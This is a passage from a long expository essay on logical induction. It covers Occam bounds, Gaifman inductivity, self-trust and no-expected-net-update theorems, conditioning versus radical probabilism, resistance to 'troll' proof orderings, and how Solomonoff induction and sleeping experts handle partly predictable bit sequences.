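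How far a price must stay from 0 and 1 depends on how simple the sentence is. Let κ(φ) be the length in bits of the shortest program that writes out φ. (The exact definition counts only the part of the input that the computer reads.) The *Occam bounds* state that for some fixed C > 0 and every sentence φ that the theory leaves open,

C × 2^(−κ(φ)) ≤ P∞(φ) ≤ 1 − C × 2^(−κ(φ)).

Suppose the language contains 1,000 new symbols that can each be true or false. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible patterns of true and false, so at least one must have a limiting price of at most 1/2¹⁰⁰⁰ dollars. But the sentence "all 1,000 are true" has a short description. If a 50-bit program can write it out, the sentence's limiting price is at least C/2⁵⁰ dollars, or about C × 10⁻¹⁵. The bounds are weak for any one sentence because C may be tiny, but they prevent a long claim from becoming almost impossible merely because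 it is long.

### Certainty about general rules

Gaifman also proposed that a reasoner who eventually sees every instance of a general rule should become certain of the rule. Logical inductors don't have this property, called *Gaifman inductivity*. For the program that always outputs 0, 1 or 2, a logical inductor becomes almost certain of each new case, but the general rule is unprovable, so by non-dogmatism its price settles below a dollar.

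No trader can exploit this doubt. Some worlds consistent with the theory contain extra "numbers" beyond 0, 1, 2 and so on, and the rule can fail for one of these even though it holds for every ordinary number. A trader who keeps buying the rule at 95 cents therefore risks an unlimited loss in those worlds.

One could relax non-dogmatism and require a reasoner to become certain of every true rule of the form "for every x, …", where a computation can check each case. Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved in 2013 that if such a reasoner also has some plausible coherence properties, it must give arbitrarily low limiting probabilities to some short true sentences of the form "for every x there is a y such that …". The conjecture that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two has this second form, because it states that there is always a larger pair. MIRI's *New report* (2014) gives the abstract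 of their proof.

A sentence about its own price shows how this can happen. Suppose a program computes the reasoner's prices, the prices converge to coherent values, and the reasoner becomes certain of every true rule of the first form. Let ψ be the sentence "for every k, there is a day after day k on which ψ costs less than 1/k dollars".

If ψ were false, there would be some k such that ψ costs at least 1/k dollars on every day after day k. You can check this rule one day at a time by running the program, so the reasoner would become certain of it. The rule contradicts ψ, so the price of ψ would tend to 0 and drop below 1/k dollars, which breaks the rule. So ψ must be true. Its price therefore keeps dropping below smaller and smaller amounts, and since the price settles, it must settle at 0. The reasoner ends up rejecting a true sentence that no theory that proves only truths could disprove.

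Garrabrant and colleagues conclude from Sawin and Demski's result that no computable method can have limiting beliefs that are Gaifman inductive, non-dogmatic and at least weakly coherent. A logical inductor's limiting beliefs are not Gaifman inductive. Suppose a logical inductor over Peano arithmetic prices the version of ψ about its own prices. The price settles above 0, so ψ is false, and for some k, ψ costs at least 1/k dollars on every day after day k. The inductor never becomes certain of this rule, although the price fits it every day. The rule contradicts ψ, so their limiting prices can't add up to more than a dollar, and ψ's is above 0.

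The alternative is to give up computability. In *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (2012), Marcus Hutter and colleagues built on Gaifman's work and looked for probabilities that are both non-dogmatic and Gaifman inductive. According to Garrabrant and colleagues, Sawin and Demski's result means that no program can approximate the probabilities Hutter's group defined.

### Can a program find coherent probabilities?

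In *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) study how hard it is to compute coherent probabilities for arithmetic. The philosopher Hilary Putnam wanted a logic of induction with a language rich enough for science and probabilities that a machine could compute. Mercier and colleagues prove that these aims conflict.

A strong version of Gaifman's requirement sets the probability of "some number has property F" to the limit, as n grows, of the probability that one of the first n numbers has F. It applies even if F involves further claims about all numbers. Suppose first that a computation can check whether a given number has F. If some number has F, Peano arithmetic can prove this, so the sentence gets probability 1. If no number has F, the probability that one of the first n numbers has it is 0 for every n, so the sentence gets probability 0. The same reasoning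 then applies to sentences built from these, one level of complexity at a time, so every true sentence of arithmetic gets probability 1 and every false one gets probability 0. By a theorem of Alfred Tarski, no formula of arithmetic can define this assignment, so no program's prices can converge to it.

Without Gaifman's requirement, a program can approach coherent probabilities in the limit. Mercier and colleagues go through all the sentences in order and accept each one unless the axioms and the earlier choices refute it, in which case they accept its negation. A program can't do this exactly, because its search for a refutation may never end. But it can assume there is no refutation and revise its choices if it finds one, and each choice eventually stops changing. The result gives every sentence a probability of 0 or 1, and averaging several such results gives less extreme probabilities.

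They also prove that a program can't do much better. Suppose a program could approach coherent probabilities from below, so that at every stage it had a guaranteed minimum for each one. It could then decide the sentences one by one, each time waiting until either "true" or "false", combined with all its earlier choices, had a minimum above 0. The program would then answer every question in arithmetic consistently, which Gödel's theorem rules out. Approaching the probabilities from above fails too, because a maximum for φ gives a minimum for "not φ".

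Mercier and colleagues don't discuss logical induction, but their result applies to the limiting prices of an inductor over Peano arithmetic. These prices are coherent, and the daily prices approach them, so no program can approach them only from below or only from above. Garrabrant and colleagues noted in 2016 that the limit can't be approached from below. The result doesn't apply to the daily prices, which a program can compute exactly because they aren't coherent.

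Mercier and colleagues consider probabilities that a program can reach only in the limit "wholly unsatisfying". You never know whether the current value is close to the final one, or even whether it is too high or too low. Scientists often use statistical methods that are exact only for infinitely large samples, but they do so when they know how fast the error shrinks. This criticism applies to a logical inductor's price for any single sentence. If φ costs 70 cents today, you can't work out from the convergence theorem how far the price may still move.

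Mercier and colleagues end their paper by asking for a computable kind of probability that learns logical facts without knowing them all from the start, and they suggest allowing worlds that may be inconsistent. Logical induction already works this way, since it calculates what shares are worth in worlds that may violate the laws of arithmetic. Affine coherence also describes the prices on day n itself, so it is useful before the limit. But it doesn't give the error rate that Mercier and colleagues ask for, and the seven prices may take any number of days to start adding up to 3.

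## Do its beliefs today agree with what it will believe later?

A logical inductor changes its prices when new theorems arrive and when its traders have had more time to calculate. If it could predict that a price was about to rise, it would be odd not to raise the price at once. Probability theory rules out such predictable changes for a Bayesian, and a logical inductor avoids them in the long run.

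### Today's probability as an average

Suppose a detective is waiting for a lab report. There is a 30% chance of a match, which would raise the probability that Miss Scarlet is the murderer to 90%. Otherwise the probability will fall to 20%. By the laws of probability, the detective's probability today must be

0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41.

A reasoner's probability today should equal the expected value of its probability tomorrow, meaning the average of the possible values weighted by how likely they are. Garrabrant and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which a reasoner who knows that tomorrow's evidence will prove Miss Scarlet guilty must already believe that she is.

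In 1984 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a stronger rule, the *reflection principle*. If you suppose that your probability for A will later be r, your probability for A on that supposition should be r now:

P(A | my later probability for A is r) = r.

David Christensen and other philosophers objected that later beliefs can have bad causes. If you are about to take a drug that will make you sure you can fly, your future confidence is no evidence that you can. Forgetting raises the same problem. You know what you ate tonight, but in a year you will probably only be able to guess from what you usually eat, and that is no reason to be unsure now. In *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle*, Spohn (2023) applies van Fraassen's principle to learning and other favorable changes, and adds a backward-looking principle for forgetting and other unfavorable ones.

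A reasoner with limited computation has a problem even without drugs or forgetting. The detective averages over possible pieces of evidence, but thinking longer can change a belief without any new evidence. The average also requires coherent probabilities, which a logical inductor doesn't have on any particular day.

### Expected values from prices

An inductor's expectation of its later prices has to be calculated from its current prices. Garrabrant and colleagues define how to calculate an expected value for any quantity X that the theory proves to have exactly one value, between 0 and 1. For example, X could be the output of a long computation, or 1 if infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two and 0 if not.

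The obvious method of estimating X can give an impossible result, because an inductor's prices may not yet reflect that X has only one value. The method divides the range from 0 to 1 into small intervals, multiplies the lower end of each interval by the price of "X lies in this interval", and adds up the results. If the inductor prices each of ten equal intervals at 50 cents, the sum is 2.25, although X can't be more than 1.

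Garrabrant and colleagues instead use the prices of sentences of the form "X is greater than this threshold". On day n there are n thresholds, and the expected value is the average price:

Eₙ(X) = [Pₙ("X > 0") + Pₙ("X > 1/n") + … + Pₙ("X > (n − 1)/n")] / n.

On day 4, the thresholds are 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. If the four sentences cost $1, 90 cents, 50 cents and 20 cents, the expected value is 2.60/4 = 0.65. An average of prices always lies between 0 and 1, even if the prices are inconsistent with each other.

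The expected value of each quantity converges over time, and the expected value of a sum approaches the sum of the expected values. If a quantity is 1 when φₙ is true and 0 when it is false, its expected value on day n approaches the price of φₙ as n grows.

### Knowing its own prices

The prices come from a program, so a theory that can describe programs can also describe the prices. "φ costs more than 70 cents on day n" is therefore a sentence with its own price. For a particular φ and n, the inductor may get this price wrong because it hasn't yet learned how the sentence is related to φ. *Introspection* is the theorem that it eventually gets such prices right for lists of sentences that a program can write out in polynomial time.

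Suppose a share of φₙ costs 80 cents on day n, but a share of "φₙ costs more than 70 cents on day n" costs only 60. A trader's formula can include the price of φₙ even if the trader can't calculate it, so the trader can buy the second share whenever φₙ costs well over 70 cents. The theory eventually proves what φₙ cost, and the second share is then worth a dollar. If such mistakes kept happening, a trader that limited how much it had at stake at any time could exploit the market.

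The trader has to reduce its order gradually as the price of φₙ approaches 70 cents, so the theorem leaves a margin around each boundary. Let aₙ and bₙ be the ends of a price range, and let δₙ be a margin that shrinks to 0. There are then errors εₙ, also shrinking to 0, such that

- if φₙ costs between aₙ + δₙ and bₙ − δₙ, the sentence "φₙ costs between aₙ and bₙ on day n" has a price above 1 − εₙ,
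- if φₙ costs less than aₙ − δₙ or more than bₙ + δₙ, that sentence has a price below εₙ.

The theorem allows the inductor to be wrong about its own price if that price is within the margin of a boundary. It also doesn't specify a day by which the errors must be small.

### A sentence about its own price

Gödel found a way to write sentences that refer to themselves. Let χₙ be the sentence "χₙ costs less than 50 cents on day n". It resembles the liar sentence, "this sentence is false", because a low price makes it true and a high price makes it false.

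If χₙ costs 40 cents on day n, it is true, and a trader who buys a share eventually gains 60 cents. If it costs 60 cents, it is false, and a trader who sells a share keeps the 60 cents. A trader could exploit any market whose price for χₙ on day n kept returning to 40 cents or less, or to 60 cents or more. The same argument works for 49 and 51 cents, or any other pair of prices on either side of 50, so the price must tend to 50 cents.

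No trader can profit by selling at exactly 50 cents and buying just below, because orders have to vary continuously with prices.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove the general result for any threshold p strictly between 0 and 1. If the threshold is 80 cents, the price on day n tends to 80 cents, getting so close that traders can't tell which side it will fall on. By recurring unbiasedness, the fraction of these sentences that are true keeps returning arbitrarily close to 80%. The price therefore seems about 80% likely to be just below the threshold when inspected by any fast method.

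"Logical Induction" compares this to a friend with a precise brain scanner asking how likely you think it is that at 10 a.m. tomorrow you will give this very claim a probability below 80%. If you become confident that you will, your confidence should drop, and if you become confident that you won't, it should rise. You end up so close to 80% that you can't predict the scanner's reading. Similarly, introspection doesn't require the inductor to predict which side of the boundary its price will be on, because the price ends up inside the margin around the boundary.

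### No expected net update

After day n, a program with enough time can calculate χₙ's exact price on that day and determine whether the sentence is true. An inductor can therefore expect to know more later. Garrabrant and colleagues describe what it should expect of its later prices using a *deferral function* f, which assigns a later day f(n) to each day n. A program must be able to compute f(n) in time polynomial in f(n). This limit depends on the later day, so f can grow quickly: f(n) could be n + 1, 10n or even 2ⁿ.

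For every list of sentences that a program can write out in polynomial time and every deferral function,

Pₙ(φₙ) − Eₙ("the price of φₙ on day f(n)") → 0.

Garrabrant and colleagues call this *no expected net update*. Suppose the nth sentence is about a program that will finish by day 2ⁿ, and the inductor is almost sure that the sentence's price on that day will be close to either 0 or a dollar. If the sentence costs 30 cents today and n is large enough, the inductor must assign about a 30% chance to the later price being close to a dollar. It can be certain that the price will change a lot, as long as it doesn't expect a rise or a fall on average.

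Suppose instead that φₙ costs 60 cents and its expected price on day f(n) is 70 cents. A trader can buy a share of φₙ for 60 cents and sell, for 70 cents, a bundle of shares that pays out whatever φₙ costs on day f(n), to within 1/n dollars. The bundle contains 1/n of a share in each of the sentences "φₙ costs more than i/n dollars on day f(n)", for i from 0 to n − 1. On day f(n), the trader sells its share of φₙ at the new price and owes about the same amount on the bundle, so it keeps about 10 cents whatever that price is. Abram Demski's essay *Radical Probabilism* (2020) uses the same pair of bets against any reasoner whose probabilities differ from its expected later ones.

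The theorem compares two beliefs held on the same day, so it doesn't show that the later prices will be accurate. It also covers only the average, where errors can cancel out. Suppose today's price of φₙ is 50 cents and the inductor thinks the later price is equally likely to be 10 or 90 cents. The expected later price is then 50 cents, as the theorem requires. But the inductor might also believe that φₙ is true in only 60% of the cases where the later price is 90 cents, and in 40% of the cases where it is 10 cents. By its current beliefs, its later prices would then be much too extreme.

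The conditional form of the theorem excludes this. It uses a weight w between 0 and 1 that may depend on the prices up to day f(n), through the kind of formula that traders use. For a quantity Xₙ,

Eₙ(Xₙ × w) − Eₙ("the expected value of Xₙ on day f(n)" × w) → 0.

In the example, Xₙ is 1 if φₙ is true and 0 otherwise. Let w be 1 if the later price is 90 cents and 0 if it is 10 cents, changing gradually between those prices. The first expected value is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 and the second is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. An inductor can't maintain this difference in the long run.

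Dividing both terms by the expected value of w gives the roughly equivalent statement that, in the cases w selects, today's expected value of Xₙ equals today's forecast of its later expected value. The division isn't informative if the probability of those cases shrinks to 0 as n grows, because a small error can then be as large as the terms being divided.

### Self-trust

The conditional form leads to a version of van Fraassen's principle that Garrabrant and colleagues call *self-trust*. In rough terms,

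P_now(φ | my later price for φ is above p) ≥ p.

Suppose φₙ costs 20 cents today and the inductor assigns a 10% probability to it costing more than 95 cents on day f(n). If n is large, the inductor must value the combined claim "φₙ is true and will cost more than 95 cents" at about 9.5 cents or more. Its probability for φₙ today, given that the later price is above 95 cents, is therefore at least about 95%. That leaves at most about 10.5 cents of today's price for the other 90% of cases, where its probability for φₙ can be at most about 12%.

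The exact theorem replaces "above p" with a weight that is 0 up to a price of pₙ, then rises steadily and reaches 1 at pₙ + δₙ:

Eₙ(truth value of φₙ × weight) ≥ pₙ × Eₙ(weight), up to an error that shrinks to 0.

A sharp boundary would make the theorem false. Let φₙ be the sentence "φₙ costs less than 50 cents on day f(n)". If the later price is 50 cents or more, φₙ is false, so its probability on that supposition should be 0, but a sharp version of self-trust would require at least 50%. An inductor gives φₙ a probability close to 0 if it supposes that the later price is exactly 50 cents, but about 50% if it supposes only that the price is extremely close to 50 cents. So it trusts its later beliefs in general but can still expect to do better than them on a paradox. Demski calls the exact reflection principle "a bit too strong" for the same reason.

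The counterexamples about drugs and forgetting don't arise here, because the later price in these theorems is the one the inductor's own program produces on day f(n), and the deductive process never removes a sentence it has proved. If a hardware fault made the machine print different numbers, the theorems wouldn't apply to them. Demski similarly says that a reasonable person trusts the outcome of careful thinking but not whatever they would believe after taking a psychedelic pill. Two people can both be rational by this standard and still not trust each other's thinking.

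Like the other guarantees, self-trust doesn't have to hold on any particular day. If someone sets all the prices for day 1,000 to 0, on day 999 the inductor may still expect the next day's prices to be normal.

### Conditioning on a new axiom

A Bayesian who learns ψ replaces the probability of φ with the conditional probability P(φ and ψ) / P(ψ). One can calculate the same ratio from an inductor's prices, but on some days the price of "φ and ψ" can be higher than the price of ψ, which would make the ratio greater than 1. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore set the conditional price to 1 whenever the price of "φ and ψ" is at least as high as the price of ψ.

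They prove that the conditional prices form a logical inductor over the theory with ψ added as an axiom, so all the theorems about logical inductors apply to them too. A bet that is called off if ψ is false shows roughly why. Suppose ψ costs 50 cents and "φ and ψ" costs 20 cents, so that the conditional price of φ is 40 cents. A trader buys one share of "φ and ψ" and sells 0.4 shares of ψ. The two trades cost nothing overall, and their value depends on the world:

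| | φ true | φ false |
|---|---|---|
| ψ true | gain of 60 cents | loss of 40 cents |
| ψ false | 0 | 0 |

If ψ is true, the result is the same as buying φ at the conditional price of 40 cents, and if ψ is false, the trader neither gains nor loses money. A trader who could exploit the conditional prices could therefore exploit the original market by placing bets of this kind there, which is impossible.

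The theorem still holds if you add a condition each day, as long as a program can write out the list of conditions in polynomial time. For example, you can start with an inductor over pure logic, condition the prices for day n on the first n axioms of Peano arithmetic, and get an inductor over Peano arithmetic.

This makes a new inductor out of an old one. It isn't how an inductor revises its own prices. If ψ appears on the list of theorems on day 50, a Bayesian would move the price of φ to 40 cents. The algorithm instead searches for new prices that suit the pool of traders. The theorem affects this search by ruling out some plausible worlds, which changes how much each trader may bet. The new price of φ may or may not be 40 cents. Prices can also change on days when no relevant theorem appears. Garrabrant and colleagues (2017) concede that this way of updating is "not very transparent",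 and they leave open the possibility of a more principled account.

On average, however, an inductor does come to expect the result of conditioning. Take a list of sentences eₙ that a program can settle by day f(n), and let the weight w in the conditional form be the later price of eₙ. For large n, this price is close to 1 if eₙ is true and close to 0 if it is false. The theorem then gives

Pₙ(φₙ and eₙ) ≈ Eₙ(later price of φₙ, counted only if eₙ is true).

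If the price of eₙ doesn't shrink to 0, we can divide by it. Today's conditional price of φₙ given eₙ is then about equal to the later price the inductor expects if eₙ turns out true. The actual later price may be higher or lower, because the inductor will also have done other computation by then.

### Radical probabilism

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey argued that rational people need not revise their beliefs by conditioning, although logical uncertainty doesn't seem to have been his motive. He called the usual view *dogmatic probabilism*. On this view, beliefs change only because of observations, an observation has probability 1 once you have made it, and the probabilities conditional on it stay the same. If you observe e, your new probability for any claim h must then equal your old probability for h given e, so you can revise your beliefs only by conditioning. Jeffrey's *radical probabilism*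 requires coherent beliefs at each time but drops those three assumptions.

There is a Dutch book argument for conditioning. Suppose you give e a probability of 50% and h a probability of 60% given e, but you plan to lower h to 40% if you learn e. A bookie sells you a ticket that pays $1 if h is true for 60 cents and promises a refund if e is false. If e is true, the bookie buys the ticket back for 40 cents and gains 20 cents. The bookie also bets 10 cents at even odds that e is false. The bookie then gains 10 cents whether or not e is true.

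Demski points out that the bookie needs to know your plan. If you have no plan, you might raise your probability for h to 80% after learning e, and the bookie would have sold the ticket too cheaply. The argument therefore supports conditioning only for people who know in advance how they will react. Someone might plan to conclude they were hallucinating if they saw a UFO land in their yard, but have no idea what they would think after seeing a convincing proof of a claim that most mathematicians reject.

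A computer's later beliefs follow from its program, so a bookie with a faster machine could calculate them in advance. This makes it hard to justify assuming that the bookie doesn't know them. Logical induction solves this by limiting the traders' computing time. A trader may know the inductor's program but can't run it ahead if that takes too long.

Jeffrey's simplest alternative to conditioning is for uncertain observations. Suppose you see a cloth in dim light and become 80% sure that it is red. Your new probability for any claim h is then a weighted average:

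0.8 × P(h | red) + 0.2 × P(h | not red).

In Demski's imagined dialogue, a dogmatic probabilist objects that you must be certain of something, such as the experience of looking at the cloth, and that you should condition on that. Jeffrey replies that no such certainty exists. The retina processes the signal before it reaches the brain, the optic nerve adds noise, and the visual system processes the signal again. You can be certain that you had some experience, but that doesn't explain why you are 80% sure the cloth is red. A Bayesian could still reply that some part of the system has to receive a definite signal, and that one can condition on having received it.

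The dogmatic probabilist also argues that a theory of rational belief should tell people how to revise their beliefs, that any rule for this makes the revisions predictable, and that predictable revisions must follow conditioning or Jeffrey's weighted average. This objection is harder to answer. Demski thinks most Bayesians would find radical probabilism uninteresting without a reply to it, and uses logical uncertainty to give one. A reasoner can know the fixed rule it follows and still be unable to predict the result, because the rule involves a calculation it hasn't finished.

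Another drawback of Jeffrey's weighted average is that the order of observations matters. Suppose sentences A and B each have a probability of 50%, with a 30% chance that both are true and a 30% chance that both are false. If you set B to 60% and then A to 60%, B ends up at 61.5%. In the reverse order, B ends up at 60% and A at 61.5%. Jeffrey regarded this as a flaw, and he and the computer scientist Judea Pearl preferred to specify the strength of the evidence instead of the resulting probability. If each observation multiplies the odds by 3 to 2, both sentences end up at about 62% in either order. Any change in coherent probabilities can be written as evidence of this kind, except one that raises a probability from 0. But writing a change this way only describes it after it has happened and gives no reason for it.

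### Misleading orders of proofs

Conditioning on a finite set of theorems gives the same result in any order. The order still matters in mathematics because there are infinitely many theorems. Someone who chooses what to prove next can manipulate a reasoner's probabilities without proving anything false, by continually postponing the theorems that would correct a false impression. Demski's *All Mathematicians are Trollable* calls such a person a troll.

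Demski proves that a troll can manipulate certain Bayesians who condition on the fact that a sentence is provable. The essay also gives a proof, mainly by Scott Garrabrant, that a troll can manipulate any computable Bayesian who conditions on the theorems themselves, if the Bayesian's probabilities obey the rules for "and", "or" and "not" and no theorem has probability 0. Let x be any sentence with a probability strictly between 0 and 1. The troll looks for a theorem y whose probability given x is at most 1/2 and proves "x implies y", which is true because y is. This rules out the cases where x is true and y is false, so the odds of x fall by at least half. The troll can repeat this as often as it likes.

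The troll can always find such a y. Otherwise, given x, every theorem would have a probability above 1/2, and every disprovable sentence would have a probability below 1/2 because its negation is a theorem. A program could then tell theorems from disprovable sentences by calculating these probabilities, but no program can do this for Peano arithmetic.

A similar trick raises the odds of x, so the troll can drive its probability below 1%, then above 99%, and repeat this forever if x stays open. If x will eventually have a proof, the troll can still make the Bayesian almost certain that it is false until the proof arrives. Demski suggests that something similar may happen to real mathematicians who come to doubt the axiom of choice, a standard axiom of set theory, after learning that it implies the Banach–Tarski paradox. (By this theorem, one can cut a ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble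 them into two balls of the original size.)

*You can't beat a troll by predicting it* explains that the troll stands for a bad order of proofs in the reasoner's own theorem prover, so a reasoner could mislead itself without any opponent. Demski was reluctant to treat this problem alone as a reason to abandon conditioning. He thought that a reasoner who revised its mathematical beliefs in any other way would want to change its own program.

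Sam Eisenstat's method avoids this dilemma by conditioning on more information. *An Untrollable Mathematician* explains that the method treats its random sequence of sentences as a prediction of which sentence will be announced next. When a theorem arrives, the reasoner conditions on that sentence having come at that point in the sequence. Every sentence φ has a fixed positive chance of being drawn, and it could always come next until it is proved or disproved. So if φ and "not φ" each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being drawn, the probability of φ stays between 0.1% and 99.9% until a theorem settles it.

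The probabilities also converge, and their limits depend only on which sentences are eventually announced, not on the order. This holds for an open sentence φ because almost all the influence on its probability comes from a finite set of other open sentences. These can be true or false in only finitely many combinations, so after some day the theorems rule out no more combinations.

A commenter on *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated* objects that these limits protect only a few sentences well. The sentences' chances of being drawn add up to 1, so fewer than 100 sentences can have a chance above 1%. For all the others, a troll may still be able to move their probabilities back and forth between 1% and 99%. But the probabilities converge, so the troll can't keep doing this forever to any one sentence.

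A logical inductor also resists the troll, but without conditioning. Its prices settle whatever the order of proofs. The algorithm sets each day's prices using only the theorems listed so far, so the troll can look at the prices before choosing the next theorem. If the troll is a program, its list of theorems is still computable, and the prices are still guaranteed to settle. But the inductor has no fixed limits like Eisenstat's 0.1% and 99.9%, and a troll could push a price very close to $0 or $1 before it settles.

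## Can a predictor learn a pattern in part of the world and leave the rest open?

A reasoner facing a troll may never learn to predict which theorem comes next, but it can still reach stable probabilities. Streams of observations raise a similar problem, because part of the data may follow a simple rule while no computation the reasoner can run predicts the rest.

In some bit sequences, every even-numbered bit repeats the one before it, as in 11 00 00 11 00 11 …, while the odd-numbered bits follow no computable rule. A good predictor should learn to predict the even bits with near certainty, whatever probabilities it assigns to the odd ones. This is hard for a predictor that only compares complete theories of the data, but easier for a market, because a trader can bet on the even bits alone.

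### Hypotheses that must predict everything

Solomonoff induction predicts data with a weighted mixture of all computable hypotheses. The weights come from feeding a universal computer random coin tosses as its program. M(x) is the probability that the output begins with the string x. A particular 10-bit program comes up with probability 1/2¹⁰, or about one in a thousand, so shorter programs get more weight. A program may also use later coin tosses as random input, so the mixture includes probabilistic hypotheses. After the string x, the predicted probability that the next bit is 1 is M(x followed by 1) / M(x).

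If a hypothesis has weight w, the mixture gives every string at least w times the probability that the hypothesis gives it. This limits how much worse the mixture's forecasts can be than the hypothesis's. *Log loss*, a standard score for forecasts, is one bit if the forecaster gave probability 1/2 to what happened, two bits if it gave 1/4, and zero if it gave probability 1. If a hypothesis has weight 1/1,024, the mixture's total log loss is never more than 10 bits higher than the hypothesis's, however long the data.

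Ray Solomonoff also proved that if a computable probability law generates the data, the forecasts converge to those of the law with probability 1. This condition is an instance of *realizability*, the assumption that the true source of the data is among the hypotheses. According to MIRI, the limit on log loss holds without this assumption, but the weights may swing between hypotheses forever, and estimates of averages or hidden quantities may be very inaccurate.

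Realizability means that one of a forecaster's hypotheses is the true environment. This is a strong assumption for a small reasoner in a large world. Kosoy (2017), in *Forecasting using incomplete models*, points out that a forecaster always needs more computation than any of the hypotheses it mixes, so under realizability the environment must be simpler than the forecaster.

### Credit for the whole sequence

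A mixture rewards each hypothesis for its predictions of all the data, and this can bury a hypothesis that is perfect on one part. Suppose a mixture contains only hypotheses A and B, which give these probabilities to the bits that actually occur:

| Hypothesis | Each odd bit | Each even bit | Each pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.54 |

A predicts with certainty that the even bits repeat and treats the odd bits as coin tosses. B predicts the odd bits well and the even bits poorly. B's weight grows relative to A's by a factor of 0.54/0.50 = 1.08 with each pair, or about 2,200-fold after 100 pairs. The mixture's probability for a repeat therefore falls towards 60%, although A has predicted every even bit correctly.

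Adding a hypothesis C that copies B on odd bits and A on even bits would solve the problem, since C gives each pair a probability of 0.9. Solomonoff's mixture contains C whenever B is computable. But the mixture's own forecasts for the odd bits may be better than those of any single computable hypothesis. Because these forecasts are not computable, no hypothesis in the mixture combines them with certainty about the even bits.

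The limit on log loss doesn't rule this out. Compared with A, it guarantees only that

loss on even bits ≤ constant + (bits saved on odd bits compared with coin tossing).

If the mixture keeps saving on the odd bits, it can keep losing on the even ones.

### The ordinary Solomonoff predictor can miss the repeats

Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011), in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, settled whether Solomonoff induction learns the even bits, a question Hutter raised in 2004. They remark that any child would quickly learn this pattern. A similar problem arises in practice in classification, where a program sees an image of a character, predicts which character it is, learns the answer and moves on to the next image. There may be a simple rule for matching images to characters but no computable law for which images appear.

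The ordinary predictor M can provably fail because, after any string, its probabilities for 0 and 1 add up to less than 1. M assigns the remaining probability to the sequence ending, since some programs print a few bits and then stop or run forever without printing more.

Lattimore and colleagues use this to build strings after which M gives a probability close to 1 that no more bits will follow. The construction starts with the empty string and a small threshold, such as 1/2²⁰. Whenever M gives one of the two one-bit extensions a value above the threshold, the construction adds the other bit. Each step lowers the string's value by more than 1/2²⁰, so the process must stop. When it does, neither extension has a value above 1/2²⁰. The string has a much higher value, because a short program can produce it from the number 20 by following the same steps. As the threshold shrinks, M's probability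 that another bit will follow the final string tends to 0.

Lattimore and colleagues join infinitely many of these strings, with ever smaller thresholds, and write every bit twice. In the resulting sequence, each even bit repeats the bit before it. But at infinitely many even positions, M's probability for the repeat stays below some fixed number less than 1, because M assigns the remaining probability to the sequence ending.

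Dividing M's probabilities for 0 and 1 by their sum fixes this. If M gives the correct bit 30%, the wrong bit 0.1% and the end of the sequence 69.9%, the normalized predictor gives the correct bit 0.300/0.301, or about 99.7%. Lattimore and colleagues prove that this predictor learns the even bits whatever the odd bits are. More generally, suppose a computable rule takes the sequence so far and either predicts the next bit or abstains. If the rule is never wrong and makes infinitely many predictions, the normalized predictor's probability for the bits the rule predicts tends to 1.

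The proof works because a program can detect when the rule is broken. Any program whose output breaks the rule can be turned into one that prints a finite string and halts, by running the rule alongside it and stopping at the first mistake. As the string gets longer, these halting programs' share of the weight of all programs whose output begins with that string shrinks toward zero, so the wrong bit's share does too.

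This also makes the ordinary predictor's failure less serious. M gives the correct bit too low a probability, but the probability it gives the wrong bit becomes negligible in comparison, so anyone who used M to guess the next bit would eventually guess every even bit correctly.

The positive result requires the rule to be deterministic and to announce when it abstains. Some computable rules never announce that they are abstaining. For example, a rule could predict that a program halts by running it until it stops, but it would never give an answer for programs that run forever. Lattimore and colleagues suspect that the theorem fails for such rules. They also leave open how fast the predictor learns. No program can compute the forecasts of either version. A program can only produce guesses that eventually approach them, with no way of knowing how close they are.

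### A trader who ignores the odd bits

Now imagine a market that sets a price before each even bit for a share that pays $1 if the bit repeats the one before. The price is 50 cents. A trader with $1 stakes half of it, which buys one share, and the bit repeats. The trader now has the 50 cents it kept and the $1 from the share, so its wealth has grown by a factor of 1.5. After ten wins it has

1.5¹⁰ ≈ 57.7 dollars,

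or about 58 times its original wealth. It makes no trades on odd bits, so they cannot cost it anything. If the rule turned out to be wrong, the trader could lose at most its original dollar.

At a price of p dollars, each win multiplies the trader's wealth by 1/2 + 1/(2p). This factor is 1.056 at 90 cents and 1.005 at 99 cents. If the price kept returning to 99 cents or less, the trader's wealth would still grow without limit. So a market that this trader can't exploit must price the repeats closer and closer to $1. In a market, hypothesis B's success on odd bits would not stop a trader from profiting by betting against its 60% forecast for the even bits.

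Garrabrant and colleagues describe their algorithm as a Solomonoff-style approach and compare it to ensemble methods in machine learning, which combine the outputs of many models. Unlike those models, traders only have to spot mistakes in the prices.

The even-bit example doesn't fit the logical induction setting exactly, because a deductive process is computable and so can't reveal odd bits that follow no computable rule. It can still list the axiom that each even bit equals the bit before it, while leaving the odd bits undecided forever. The price of "bit 2n equals bit 2n − 1" on day n then tends to $1, although the inductor is never given any of the bits. Garrabrant and colleagues mention that one could also build an inductor that receives a random bit each day, but they don't develop the idea.

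### Experts who may abstain

Online learning, the study of forecasters that predict one outcome after another, has a similar method called *sleeping experts*. An expert is any source of forecasts, and it may sleep, or give no forecast, in some rounds. The forecaster takes a weighted average of the awake experts' forecasts, then adjusts only those experts' weights, keeping their total the same.

Suppose expert A is certain that even bits repeat and makes no forecast for odd bits, while expert B always says 50%. They start with equal weights, so the first combined forecast for a repeat is 75%. When the bit repeats, A's weight rises to 2/3. Only B forecasts the next odd bit, and B's weight doesn't change. If even bits keep repeating, the next combined forecasts for a repeat are 83%, 90% and 94%.

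Leaving a sleeping expert's weight alone is equivalent to assuming that the expert agreed with the combined forecast. A and the forecaster therefore have the same loss on the rounds that A sleeps through, and these losses cancel when you compare their totals. The limit on log loss then applies to the even bits alone. A started with a weight of 1/2, so the forecaster can lose at most one bit in total on the even bits. With 1,024 experts of equal weight, it could lose at most ten bits.

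With a finite list of experts, a program can easily combine the forecasts of those that are making one. Using the same method in Solomonoff's mixture would require a hypothesis that copies the mixture's own forecasts on odd bits. Those forecasts aren't computable, so the mixture doesn't contain such a hypothesis.

### In what sense an inductor outdoes Solomonoff

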